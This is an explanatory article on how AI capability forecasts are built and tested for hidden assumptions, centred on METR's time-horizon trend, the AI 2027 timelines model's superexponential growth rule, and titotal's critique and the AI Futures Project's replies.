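# Testing AI Capability Forecasts for Hidden Single-Path Assumptions

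## How AI capability forecasts are built, and what a single-path assumption is

An AI capability forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will be able to do a stated task, such as writing software as well as a good engineer or running a research project without human help. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US policy institute RAND, find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power have all moved towards earlier dates but still differ widely. The markets and the computing-power models centre on the 2030s, while respondents to the latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some, but not all, of the disagreement in this field arises because people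 are forecasting different things.

Forecasts that extrapolate a trend have four parts: a milestone, a measured trend, a rule for extending the trend into the future, and a threshold. The milestone is the ability being forecast, and the trend is a rising number that seems relevant to it. The threshold is the value of that number at which the forecaster expects the milestone to arrive. The threshold is therefore a judgement, whereas the milestone is an event in the world, such as a company no longer needing its programmers. Since nobody knows these numbers well, most forecasters use probability distributions instead of single values, and the resulting forecast is a range of dates.

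### Time horizons

The trend behind much recent forecasting comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a group in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Models soon reached the top of the scale on ordinary benchmarks, and scores on different benchmarks could not be compared. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore measured AI by how long tasks take people. They assembled 170 tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours. For example, picking the shell script out of four file names takes about three seconds, and making a trading program run 30 times faster with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and AI models from 2019 onwards then tried the same tasks, about eight times each.

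Models succeed less often as the human time goes up. For each model METR fitted an S-shaped curve to this decline:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. So h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a probability of 80%, and it is four to six times shorter.

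GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works, and that agents usually finish much faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as a one-hour task. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the two hours are not the time an experienced employee would need. When Kwa and colleagues tried out issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

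People also disagree about what the horizon measures. Some read it as the intrinsic difficulty of a task, something like its number of steps. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends a human-relative reading, in which only the time people need counts. An AI that could do everything people can, however long it takes them, would have an unlimited horizon on the human-relative reading, but on the intrinsic reading some tasks would always be beyond it.

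Measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as harder to measure.

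The slope also depends on the period and the tasks. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 with a larger task set, compared with 165 days with the older set. Each doubling may also not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

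### From a trend to a date

To turn the trend into a forecast, Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of one month of human work, or 167 hours. They reasoned that an AI that could do month-long tasks could write large applications, and that new employees start to be useful after about a month. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is a reason to choose 167 hours over 100 or 500.

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every T months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the exponential forecast:

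time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the model behind the AI 2027 scenario, started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. One work-month is 10,020 minutes, or 668 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 9.4 times to reach one work-month. At 4.5 months per doubling, that takes about 42 months, from March 2025 to September 2028.

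The forecast time depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so a threshold ten times higher requires only 3.3 more doublings and adds about 15 months. But the forecast time is proportional to the doubling time, so using METR's long-run figure of seven months instead of 4.5 increases it from 42 months to 66.

This is why a forecaster can be very unsure of the threshold and still arrive at a fairly definite date. Eli Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon that a superhuman programmer would need on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that he doubted METR's tasks were a good proxy for real work, and thought an enormous horizon on them might correspond to a few months on the job. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of more than 14,000, but on the exponential rule, with doublings every 4.5 months, they would be reached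 about 62 months apart.

METR chose an exponential because a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse. It rejected a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because the data showed no slowdown yet, and without one, tiny differences in the measurements produce very different ceilings. This is good evidence that an exponential describes the past but weaker evidence that it will describe the future, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledged. They expected that training models to act as agents, and later the automation of AI research, would probably speed up the trend, and that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down.

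### Wide ranges and single paths

Forecasters usually use Monte Carlo sampling to turn uncertain inputs into a range of possible dates. A computer randomly draws a doubling time and a threshold from the forecaster's distribution for each, calculates the date when the threshold would be reached, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws that reach the threshold before 2028 is the forecast's probability of reaching it before that year.

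Lifland and Jurkovic gave the doubling time an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They used a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so half the central value is as likely as double it. With the threshold kept at one work-month, the exponential formula gives a date in early 2027 for a doubling time of 2.5 months and in the spring of 2032 for one of 9 months.

Within each draw, the horizon doubles at a constant rate until it crosses the threshold. No draw includes a plateau, a year without new chips, or a discovery partway through that speeds up later doublings. The five-year spread therefore reflects uncertainty about the speed of progress along a single path, and more draws would not add other paths.

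Kwa and colleagues tested METR's extrapolation by randomly perturbing their data, 10,000 times for each source of noise, and got an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. They noted in the chart's caption that the interval did not account for future changes in the trend, or for whether the results carry over to real work, and that these two sources made up most of their uncertainty.

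A *parameter* is a number that goes into a model, such as the 4.5-month doubling time. The model's *structure* is the set of equations and causal links that use these numbers, including the rule that every doubling takes equally long.

A *single-path assumption* is a premise that progress will follow one particular course, so the forecast varies only within that course. For example, a driver might predict her arrival time by calculating it for every speed from 80 to 120 kilometres an hour, without asking whether the bridge on her route is open. Her prediction is usually fine because the bridge is usually open, but her range of arrival times misleads anyone who thinks it also covers a closed bridge.

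A *backstop assumption* keeps a forecast's conclusion roughly the same even when its other inputs change a great deal. For example, a student might project his bank balance for the coming year. He tries higher rent, fewer shifts at work and more expensive food, but the balance never falls below zero because somewhere in the spreadsheet he has assumed that his parents will cover any shortfall. The projection seems robust only because of that assumption.

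A forecast can have a single path or a backstop without having the other. The exponential example follows a single path but has no backstop, since its date moves without limit as the doubling time changes. To find a backstop, one has to change the inputs by a large amount and see whether the answer barely moves, which is a different check from the one for a fixed path.

### Ways of varying a forecast

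Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much the result changes. Cost estimators have long used it, and some of their advice applies to AI capability forecasts. *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), tells analysts to always include the factors most likely to change, such as assumptions made for lack of knowledge. GAO does not consider it a valid analysis to vary factors by a subjective percentage. It suggests using a tornado chart, a bar chart that shows which parameters affect the estimate most.

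The bars in such a chart often come from changing one input at a time while the rest stay at their central values. Nikola Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman programmer, for instance, had an 80% interval of 16 to 4,000 hours. With a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months, the exponential formula puts the low end 27 months away and the high end 63. With the threshold fixed at its median of about 250 hours, varying the doubling time across its interval gives 25 to 90 months. This method is easy to follow and shows which input deserves more research, but it leaves out combinations. If the doubling time and the threshold are both at the high ends of their intervals, the wait is 126 months, well beyond either bar.

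Global sensitivity analysis uses Monte Carlo runs to vary all the inputs together, then calculates how much of the total spread in the results each input accounts for, alone and jointly with others. Rare combinations of inputs appear in the results with appropriately low probability. But the equations stay the same unless the forecaster also draws the choice of equation at random.

Scenario analysis starts with an event, such as a blockade that cuts off the supply of advanced chips or a law that halts large training runs for two years. The analyst changes whatever the event would change, which may include several inputs at once and some of the causal links, and follows the consequences. This often produces no probability, which some readers consider a serious drawback. But Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic conditions,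 because officials can learn little from a bare probability about what their own decisions would do. They also want people outside the AI laboratories to attack the core assumptions of influential models, much as others already do in climate modelling.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. Several research supplements accompanied it. Lifland, the group's in-house forecaster, and Jurkovic, who also co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper, wrote the one on timelines. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed independent estimates; the AI Futures Project thanks Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Sergio Abriola and Tolga Bilge for forecasts across the whole project.

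Lifland and Jurkovic's milestone was the Superhuman Coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The full definition requires that the company be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. The SC does not have to choose which experiments to run. The forecast was conditional on no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant supply chain disruption.

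They estimated the date in two ways. The *time-horizon extension* is an elaborate version of the formula above, with these inputs (80% intervals in brackets):

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Present 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Threshold on METR's tasks | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
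| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that it is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that it is subexponential | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of in-house models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The thresholds are in working time, with 2,000 hours to the year. In a superexponential draw, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in a subexponential draw, 10% more. The simulation therefore samples the growth rule as well as the numbers. It also models AI systems speeding up AI research as they improve, so the remaining progress takes less calendar time.

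*Benchmarks and gaps*, the method that Lifland trusted more, begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR had already compared people and AI systems. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best AI scores and expected AI to match the best humans sometime in 2026. They then listed the gaps that would remain. The system would still have to handle month-long projects and very large codebases, work without automatic feedback, manage several interdependent projects, know the company's own specialities, and become cheap and fast. They added a last gap for anything they had not thought of.

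For each gap, the forecasters estimated how many months it would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland's median was 18 months for long projects and 6 for missing feedback, while FutureSearch estimated 18 for missing feedback. The simulation draws a size for every gap, with a positive correlation, because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too. It then adds up the gaps and converts the total into calendar time, adjusting for two changes in the pace of progress. AI assistance speeds progress up, and a Superhuman Coder would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate and by 5.5 in Jurkovic's. Slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers slows it down from about 2028 or 2029.

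Last came an all-things-considered forecast, in which each forecaster adjusted the output by judgement for matters outside the models, such as geopolitics and the state of the economy. The medians and 80% intervals of April 2025 were:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
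| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project described 2027, the year in the scenario's title, as the mode, or single most likely year, and said that the full model's median came later. A long tail of late dates can put the median years after the mode. Jurkovic came closest to 2027, with a median of October 2027 from benchmarks and gaps, but he too moved to 2028 once he had taken everything into account. The group has since written that it published the model to show why it thought 2027 was plausible. Its best-known critic, titotal, agrees in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that none of the authors took 2027 as the median. Lifland revised both methods in May 2025, and at the end of that year the group replaced them with a single new model, which it described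 in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

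## Reading the equations: a growth curve that fixes the date by itself

Lifland and Jurkovic gave slightly less than half of the probability in their time-horizon extension to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. This seemingly small change to the exponential forecast puts an upper limit on the waiting time, and the limit does not depend on how capable AI is today or how capable it has to become.

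### From a 10% rule to a limit

At the model's central values, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling shortens α. The doubling times then form a geometric series, and the first n of them add up to

time for n doublings = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches T₀ ÷ α but never exceeds it. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the limit is 45 months, or December 2028 when counted from March 2025. Ten doublings take 29 months and twenty take just under 40. All later doublings, however many, fit into the remaining five and a half months.

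The write-up contains no equation for this curve, so titotal, a computational physicist, derived one in June 2025. Starting from a horizon of H₀, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt ÷ T₀)^(log 2 ÷ log(1 − α))

At the central values, the horizon is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), with t in months. At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that the bracket is negative, and raising a negative number to this fractional power gives a complex number. When titotal entered the year 2030 into a calculator, the result was −2542 − 11372i. titotal acknowledged that this does not make the curve wrong. Many useful formulas break down outside their range, and the simulation stops using this one once the horizon reaches the threshold.

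But the limit affects the forecast long before the horizon gets there. A threshold of one work-month takes 28 months instead of the exponential rule's 42, and a threshold ten times higher adds only 5 months instead of 15. The next table gives the number of months to Lifland's median threshold of ten years and to both ends of his 80% interval, for several values of α and a first doubling time of 4.5 months:

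| Shortening per doubling (α) | One work-month | Ten work-years | 1,200 work-years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 42 | 73 | 104 | none |
| 0.05 | 34 | 51 | 63 | 90 |
| 0.10 | 28 | 37 | 41 | 45 |
| 0.15 | 23 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The ends of Lifland's interval are about five years apart on the exponential rule, but only about one year apart on the 10% rule.

The date does depend on α and on the doubling time. Changing α from 0.10 to 0.05 doubles the limit, and changing it to 0.15 cuts it to 30 months. Yet the April 2025 model used exactly 10% in every superexponential draw, and titotal complained that nobody had explained why. Lifland added uncertainty about α in May 2025, which moved his median by only about a month. Widening a parameter's range around the same centre often leaves the median nearly unchanged, so this small shift is weak evidence about what would happen if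 the centre were wrong.

The time until the limit is also proportional to the doubling time. With α at 0.1, it is always ten doubling times, so the model's 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time puts the limit anywhere between April 2027 and September 2032. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a slope that METR has had to estimate from few models. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks caused this drop by lowering the estimates for older models, such as GPT-4, and raising those for some recent ones; AI had not sped up in the meantime. Under the 10% rule, that revision alone would bring the limit forward by 200 days.

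### The 15-nanosecond test

Titotal looked into the curve because of an experiment by the Reddit user mambo-12345, who changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon could do nothing at all, so one would expect the change to move the forecast by decades.

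Lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds makes it 60 billion times shorter, which adds about 36 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the exponential wait for a one-work-month threshold rises from three and a half years to about 17, while the superexponential wait rises from 28 months to 45. Titotal went further, using a starting horizon of one nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years. Under the 10% rule, the horizon reaches that threshold about two hours before the 45 months are up.

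The early peak in the Reddit experiment comes from the superexponential draws, where the limit holds the dates in place. In the other draws, the additional doublings take their full time, which moves the median eight years later than its original value of 2027. The forecast as a whole responded to the starting horizon, which is a point in its favour, but a reader who looked only at the most likely year would have seen no response. The 10% rule is a backstop assumption because it keeps the peak in place even when other inputs take absurd values.

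### A doubling time for each level of ability

The AI Futures Project replied to titotal in late 2025. It argues that the 15-nanosecond test should not lower the starting horizon without also lengthening the doubling time. In its view, doublings get easier because the AI has become more capable, not because time has passed, so the doubling time depends on the AI's current ability. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, then the previous one took 5 months, the one before that 5.6, and so on. At 15 nanoseconds, a single doubling takes about 16 years, and reaching a work-month takes about 160 years. Lowering the starting horizon therefore shifts the whole curve to the right, which removes the paradox.

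The same reasoning works in the other direction. Suppose forecasters made this calculation when AI already had a horizon of 100 years. Under the 10% rule, they would observe a doubling every 17 days. If they kept that doubling time but set their model's starting horizon to 15 minutes, they would conclude that an AI that can barely fix a small bug is six months away from doing everything. They would obviously be making a mistake, and mambo-12345 made the same mistake in reverse.

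A 15-nanosecond horizon that doubles in 4.5 months lies on a much steeper curve than the one Lifland and Jurkovic had in mind, so the test does not show that they believed something absurd. Lifland had already written in May 2025 that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance of superexponential growth at that horizon. He changed the model accordingly, so that a quarter of the draws are superexponential from the start, a tenth are subexponential, and nearly all the rest switch from exponential to superexponential growth at some longer horizon. Titotal found this odd too, and asked why a trend should stay exactly exponential up to a randomly chosen point and then become superexponential.

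However, the answer does not change the forecast from the real starting point. From 15 minutes, the limit is still 45 months and the threshold still hardly matters. The answer also covers only one reason for changing the starting horizon, which is to imagine a world where AI is less capable. The shifted curve is correct in that case. Another reason is that the measurements might be off by a constant factor. METR's outside contractors, for instance, were 5 to 18 times slower than its staff on the same code. If every horizon should be divided by a number in that range, all the points on METR's graph would move down together without changing the slope, so the doubling time would stay the same. The forecaster would then need to pair a lower horizon with the original doubling time of 4.5 months. The wait for a one-work-month horizon would lengthen by 10 to 19 months under exponential growth, but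 by only 4 to 6 months under superexponential growth.

### The exponential draws accelerate too

Lifland and Jurkovic could not defend the 10% rule by citing the obvious reason to expect accelerating progress, which is that better AI helps with AI research. This is because the simulation adds that effect separately in every draw, as titotal pointed out.

The growth curve sets how much progress is needed, measured in months at the 2024 pace. The simulation then works through this amount one day at a time, raising the pace as it goes. By Lifland's median estimates, AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the Superhuman Coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of progress, and computing power, which gets no speedup, accounts for the other half. The overall pace therefore rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times the 2024 rate, though a bug made it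 rise too quickly in between. In an "exponential" draw with a 4.5-month doubling time, the first doubling takes about 4.3 months of real time, and the last takes less than one month.

This acceleration is milder than the 10% rule in that its pace depends on how far AI has progressed toward the threshold, as a share of the total. Reaching a threshold that requires twice as many doublings therefore still takes about twice as long, so the choice of threshold still affects the forecast date. But the acceleration also made the range of growth curves in the model narrower than the labels suggested. Both forecasters gave exponential and superexponential draws a combined probability of 90%, and in all of these draws the horizon normally grows faster than exponentially in real time. Lifland and Jurkovic have since added to the write-up that the labels describe growth before AI research automation.

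To keep the two effects apart, the AI Futures Project now states its claim in terms of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Each doubling of the horizon requires some growth in effective compute, which the project measures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The *doubling difficulty growth factor*, d, is the number of orders of magnitude needed for one doubling divided by the number needed for the previous doubling. It equals 1 − α, so the April 2025 model had d = 0.9 in its superexponential draws. At d = 1, the horizon grows exponentially as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate. The dispute is about whether d is below 1 and, if so, by how much.

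### Whether time horizons become unlimited

The project's main argument relies on the human-relative reading of horizons. Suppose AI eventually becomes much better than people at coding tasks of every length. That AI will succeed often enough at any task, however long it takes people, so its horizon is infinite. If building such an AI takes a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to become infinite at a finite point. An exponential curve never does that, so growth must be faster than exponential, at least near the end. Kwa and colleagues had made the same argument in METR's original paper.

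In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic were less sure of this. They put the argument in a footnote and doubted that horizons would ever be infinite, because METR grades AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats people. If AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people, the horizon stays finite. Titotal noted that the argument in the footnote was the only one offered for a curve that goes to infinity, and that Lifland and Jurkovic did not endorse it.

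The project distinguishes three things that could happen to a superhuman AI's success rate as tasks get longer. The rate might rise, because the project's definition allows the AI more time and computing power on longer tasks. It might fall but level off above 80%. Or it might drop below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would make the AI's 80% horizon huge but finite. The project considers this last possibility much less likely than the other two.

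Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times faster. If their performance involved no luck, they would finish every task that an ordinary programmer can finish. If luck does matter, they can make 100 attempts in the time allowed. Even if each attempt has only a 2% chance of working, there is an 87% chance that at least one will work, so these programmers would still reach the 80% success threshold on tasks of any length. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can recognise which one has worked. Neither is guaranteed on a project that takes decades, where the same misconception could ruin every attempt.

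Titotal objects to the idea of an infinite horizon. Taken literally, it means AI could complete a task that would take a person infinite time, and there is no reason to think that AI is heading toward that ability. Even a thousand-year horizon means doing what would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years. (Titotal first wrote that this would require superintelligence, but withdrew the claim after readers pointed out that some existing software took a thousand person-years to write.) The objection is strongest on the intrinsic reading of horizons and weaker on the human-relative one, where AI only has to keep up with people.

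The intrinsic reading also offers a simple explanation of why the trend has been exponential. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper that compares bounded and unbounded measures of AI progress, takes this explanation from theoretical work by Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a task has n steps, the AI gets each step wrong with probability ε, and one error ruins the whole task. The AI then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives a horizon of about 0.69 ÷ ε steps, so an AI that errs on 1% of steps has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that errs on 0.1% has a horizon of about 693. Error rates usually fall as a power of training compute. Since training compute has grown exponentially, error rates shrink exponentially and the horizon grows exponentially, with d = 1. The horizon becomes infinite only if the AI stops making errors.

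The weak point in this explanation is its assumption that one error ruins the task. People constantly make mistakes on long projects and then fix them. If AI learns to do the same, the steps are no longer independent, and the horizon can grow much faster than the error rate falls. Much of the disagreement about d seems to be about whether AI will learn this. The evidence so far slightly favours d = 1. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites work that found a power-law relationship between horizons and training compute, which means that each doubling of the horizon requires multiplying compute by the same factor. However, some of the horizons in that work were estimated from other benchmark scores rather than measured directly.

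Measurement cannot settle the question of infinite horizons. The project concedes that nobody could in practice extend METR's task set to the lengths it has in mind. It keeps the human-relative definition because METR's data are based on how long tasks take humans and because it has not found a precise way to measure intrinsic difficulty.

The argument does not give a date, even if it is correct. If α were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the horizon would still become infinite, but after 37 years, and it would reach a work-month in 40 or 41 months, barely sooner than under the exponential rule. The argument establishes only that the curve bends upwards somewhere. To conclude that the bend matters by 2028, the project adds the judgement that a sudden change just before the end is unlikely, so the acceleration should become noticeable earlier. Lifland calls this his best guess.

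The project also sketches a version of the argument for readers who think horizons will always be finite. In this version, a superintelligent AI might have a horizon of a million or a billion years, and no exponential that roughly fits the past would reach that by the date other methods forecast for superintelligence. But an exponential that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months passes a million work-years in 2037 and a billion in 2041. So this version persuades only people who already expect superintelligence before then, or who think the true doubling time is longer.

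### Whether long tasks get easier to master

Separately, the AI Futures Project argues that short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while long ones depend mostly on what it calls *long-horizon agency*: planning, breaking a problem into parts, sensing which approach is promising, and noticing mistakes. Someone on a year-long project divides it up, tries one part, and then moves on, tries again or rethinks the plan, and may have to repeat this process within each part. These skills are so similar across projects that an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once. Knowledge transfers less well, since learning one programming library does not teach you another. Each doubling of task length should therefore take less effort as AI moves to longer tasks.

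The project illustrates this by comparing the doubling from one minute to two with the one from 1,000 years to 2,000. Under the 10% rule, the first takes nearly seven months and the second takes 12 days.

Few people would dispute that the same skills recur in long projects, but titotal doubts that the conclusion holds even for people, and doubts it much more for language models, which learn from examples. The internet has many tutorials for short tasks but very little showing how someone spent a year on a project. An amateur can do many one-week jobs by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a one-year job usually requires someone with years of experience. Lifland and Jurkovic recognised part of this problem in April 2025. They wrote that the pattern might not carry over from people to AI, which had done better on knowledge than on general reasoning, and that each longer horizon might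 require a lot of training on tasks of that length.

Titotal also asked for a measurement of how much easier doublings become, and there is still none at the relevant task lengths. In the range where data exist, Fithian's reanalysis shows doublings instead getting harder after about 30 minutes. The project could reply that its argument is about tasks lasting weeks or months, and the tasks Fithian analysed are too short to test that.

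Lifland relied on his experience as a programmer in place of data. He estimated how hard it is to get from one hour to four, from one week to four, and from one year to four, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. They implied a d of about 0.93 from hours to weeks and about 0.7 from weeks to years. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He found no other function that was as simple and fitted his intuitions better, so he kept the same curve for the next model, with a median d of 0.92. He judged that 0.7 fitted the past poorly and was too aggressive compared with other trends.

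These estimates are honest and unusually well documented, but they are one person's impressions, and small differences between them change the result a lot. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the limit is 64 months if d is 0.93 and 56 months if d is 0.92. Lifland's answers roughly imply a d of 0.93 up to a horizon of two work-weeks and 0.7 from there on. That gives a limit of 37 months, so a curve that accelerates less at first than the published one can still reach infinity sooner.

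### What the measurements add

Lifland and Jurkovic's other evidence was that progress had recently sped up. METR's doubling time was about 3.5 months for 2024 and early 2025, compared with seven months for the whole period since 2019. Titotal thought this could be noise, a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, or a move to a faster exponential, and that none of these would justify the 10% rule. The AI Futures Project agrees that the speedup is weak evidence and says it relies more on the conceptual arguments. But it has become more confident overall and now thinks it should have given superexponential growth more than 45%.

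The authors marked one of their original footnotes as mistaken after Titotal pointed out an error in it. The footnote had suggested that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to, and that accounting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training had finished, and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, after one. But the effect goes the other way. If recent models reach the public sooner, the release dates on METR's graph are closer together than the dates when training finished, and the true trend is slower than it looks.

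Later data strengthen the evidence for the speedup itself. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, compared four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's horizons. The best fit across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, so this looks more like a switch to a faster exponential than like doubling times that keep shrinking. But several accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, and Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate.

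The difference hardly matters for some thresholds. If the horizon had doubled every 89 days from its starting point of 15 minutes, with no further acceleration, it would reach one work-month after about 27 months, almost exactly the same time as under the 10% rule. But reaching Lifland's median threshold of ten years would take 48 months instead of 37, and reaching 1,200 years would take 68 instead of 41.

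## Changing one input at a time

By titotal's count, the time-horizon extension had nine parameters, and benchmarks and gaps added about five more. Forecasters often use *parameter sweeps* to find out which parameters matter, changing one input at a time. If the forecast date barely moves, they usually conclude that the input is unimportant. That conclusion was unsafe for several inputs of the April 2025 model, because nobody had tested them in a way that could have changed the forecast.

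### Inputs without a real test

Two inputs, α and the 15-minute starting horizon, had no range, although METR's graph has clear error bars. A fixed input gets no bar in a tornado chart, so readers who use the chart to find the important assumptions will miss it.

Fixing the starting horizon caused little error. If the true figure was half as long and the doubling time stayed the same, an exponential forecast would move 4.5 months later, and a superexponential one with a threshold of one work-month would move less than two months. Fixing α was a bigger problem because the limit depends heavily on it. Titotal fitted the superexponential curve to METR's data, estimating all three numbers together, and got a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. With those values, the limit is 55 months away instead of 45, and the curve reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold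 in 43 months instead of 37.

Lifland and Jurkovic varied the ceiling of the logistic curve that they fitted to RE-Bench scores. Data cannot show where such a ceiling lies until growth has clearly slowed. When titotal let a program choose the ceiling, the result was that AI had almost reached it already, which titotal did not believe. Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess, and they chose 2.0, compared with the 1.5 they gave as the best human score. They then tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the forecast changed little.

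If the curve has a ceiling L, a steepness k and a midpoint at time m, it reaches a score of 1.5 at

time = m + (1 ÷ k) × ln(1.5 ÷ (L − 1.5))

The logarithm is 0.7 for a ceiling of 2.25, 1.1 for 2.0 and 1.8 for 1.75. At 1.55 it is 3.4, and it grows without limit as the ceiling approaches 1.5. Below that there is no solution. With a ceiling of 1.4, as titotal pointed out, AI never matches the best humans. (Fitting the curve again for each ceiling also changes m and k, which alters the waiting times but not the break at 1.5.)

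Every ceiling that Lifland and Jurkovic tried implied that AI would eventually reach 1.5, so their test could only show how soon. A ceiling below 1.5 was unlikely, because they estimated that people had scored 1.5, which means the tasks allow it. But they could have given it a probability. If they had given it a 5% chance, 5% of the draws would never have reached 1.5, and those draws would have belonged in the tail of the forecast.

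Choosing a different ceiling would not have changed the simulation's results, because the simulation did not use the fitted curve. Titotal found nothing in the code that used the RE-Bench data. The simulation drew the date of matching the best humans from an interval each forecaster had entered by hand. The fitted curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, whereas Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

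Titotal first called this a falsehood, believing the write-up had left out the hand-entered dates. The dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section. Titotal apologised and withdrew the word, but still thought most readers would assume the curve's output went into the simulation.

Lifland answered that the curve had "informed" the estimates. That is a reasonable way to use a fit that depends on a guessed ceiling, and his much wider interval is consistent with not fully trusting it. The answer is less convincing for Jurkovic, whose most likely date was in the second half of 2025, before the curve's interval began. Relying on judgement also makes his estimate hard to check, because anyone can rerun the program with a ceiling of 1.4, but that wouldn't show how his estimate would have changed.

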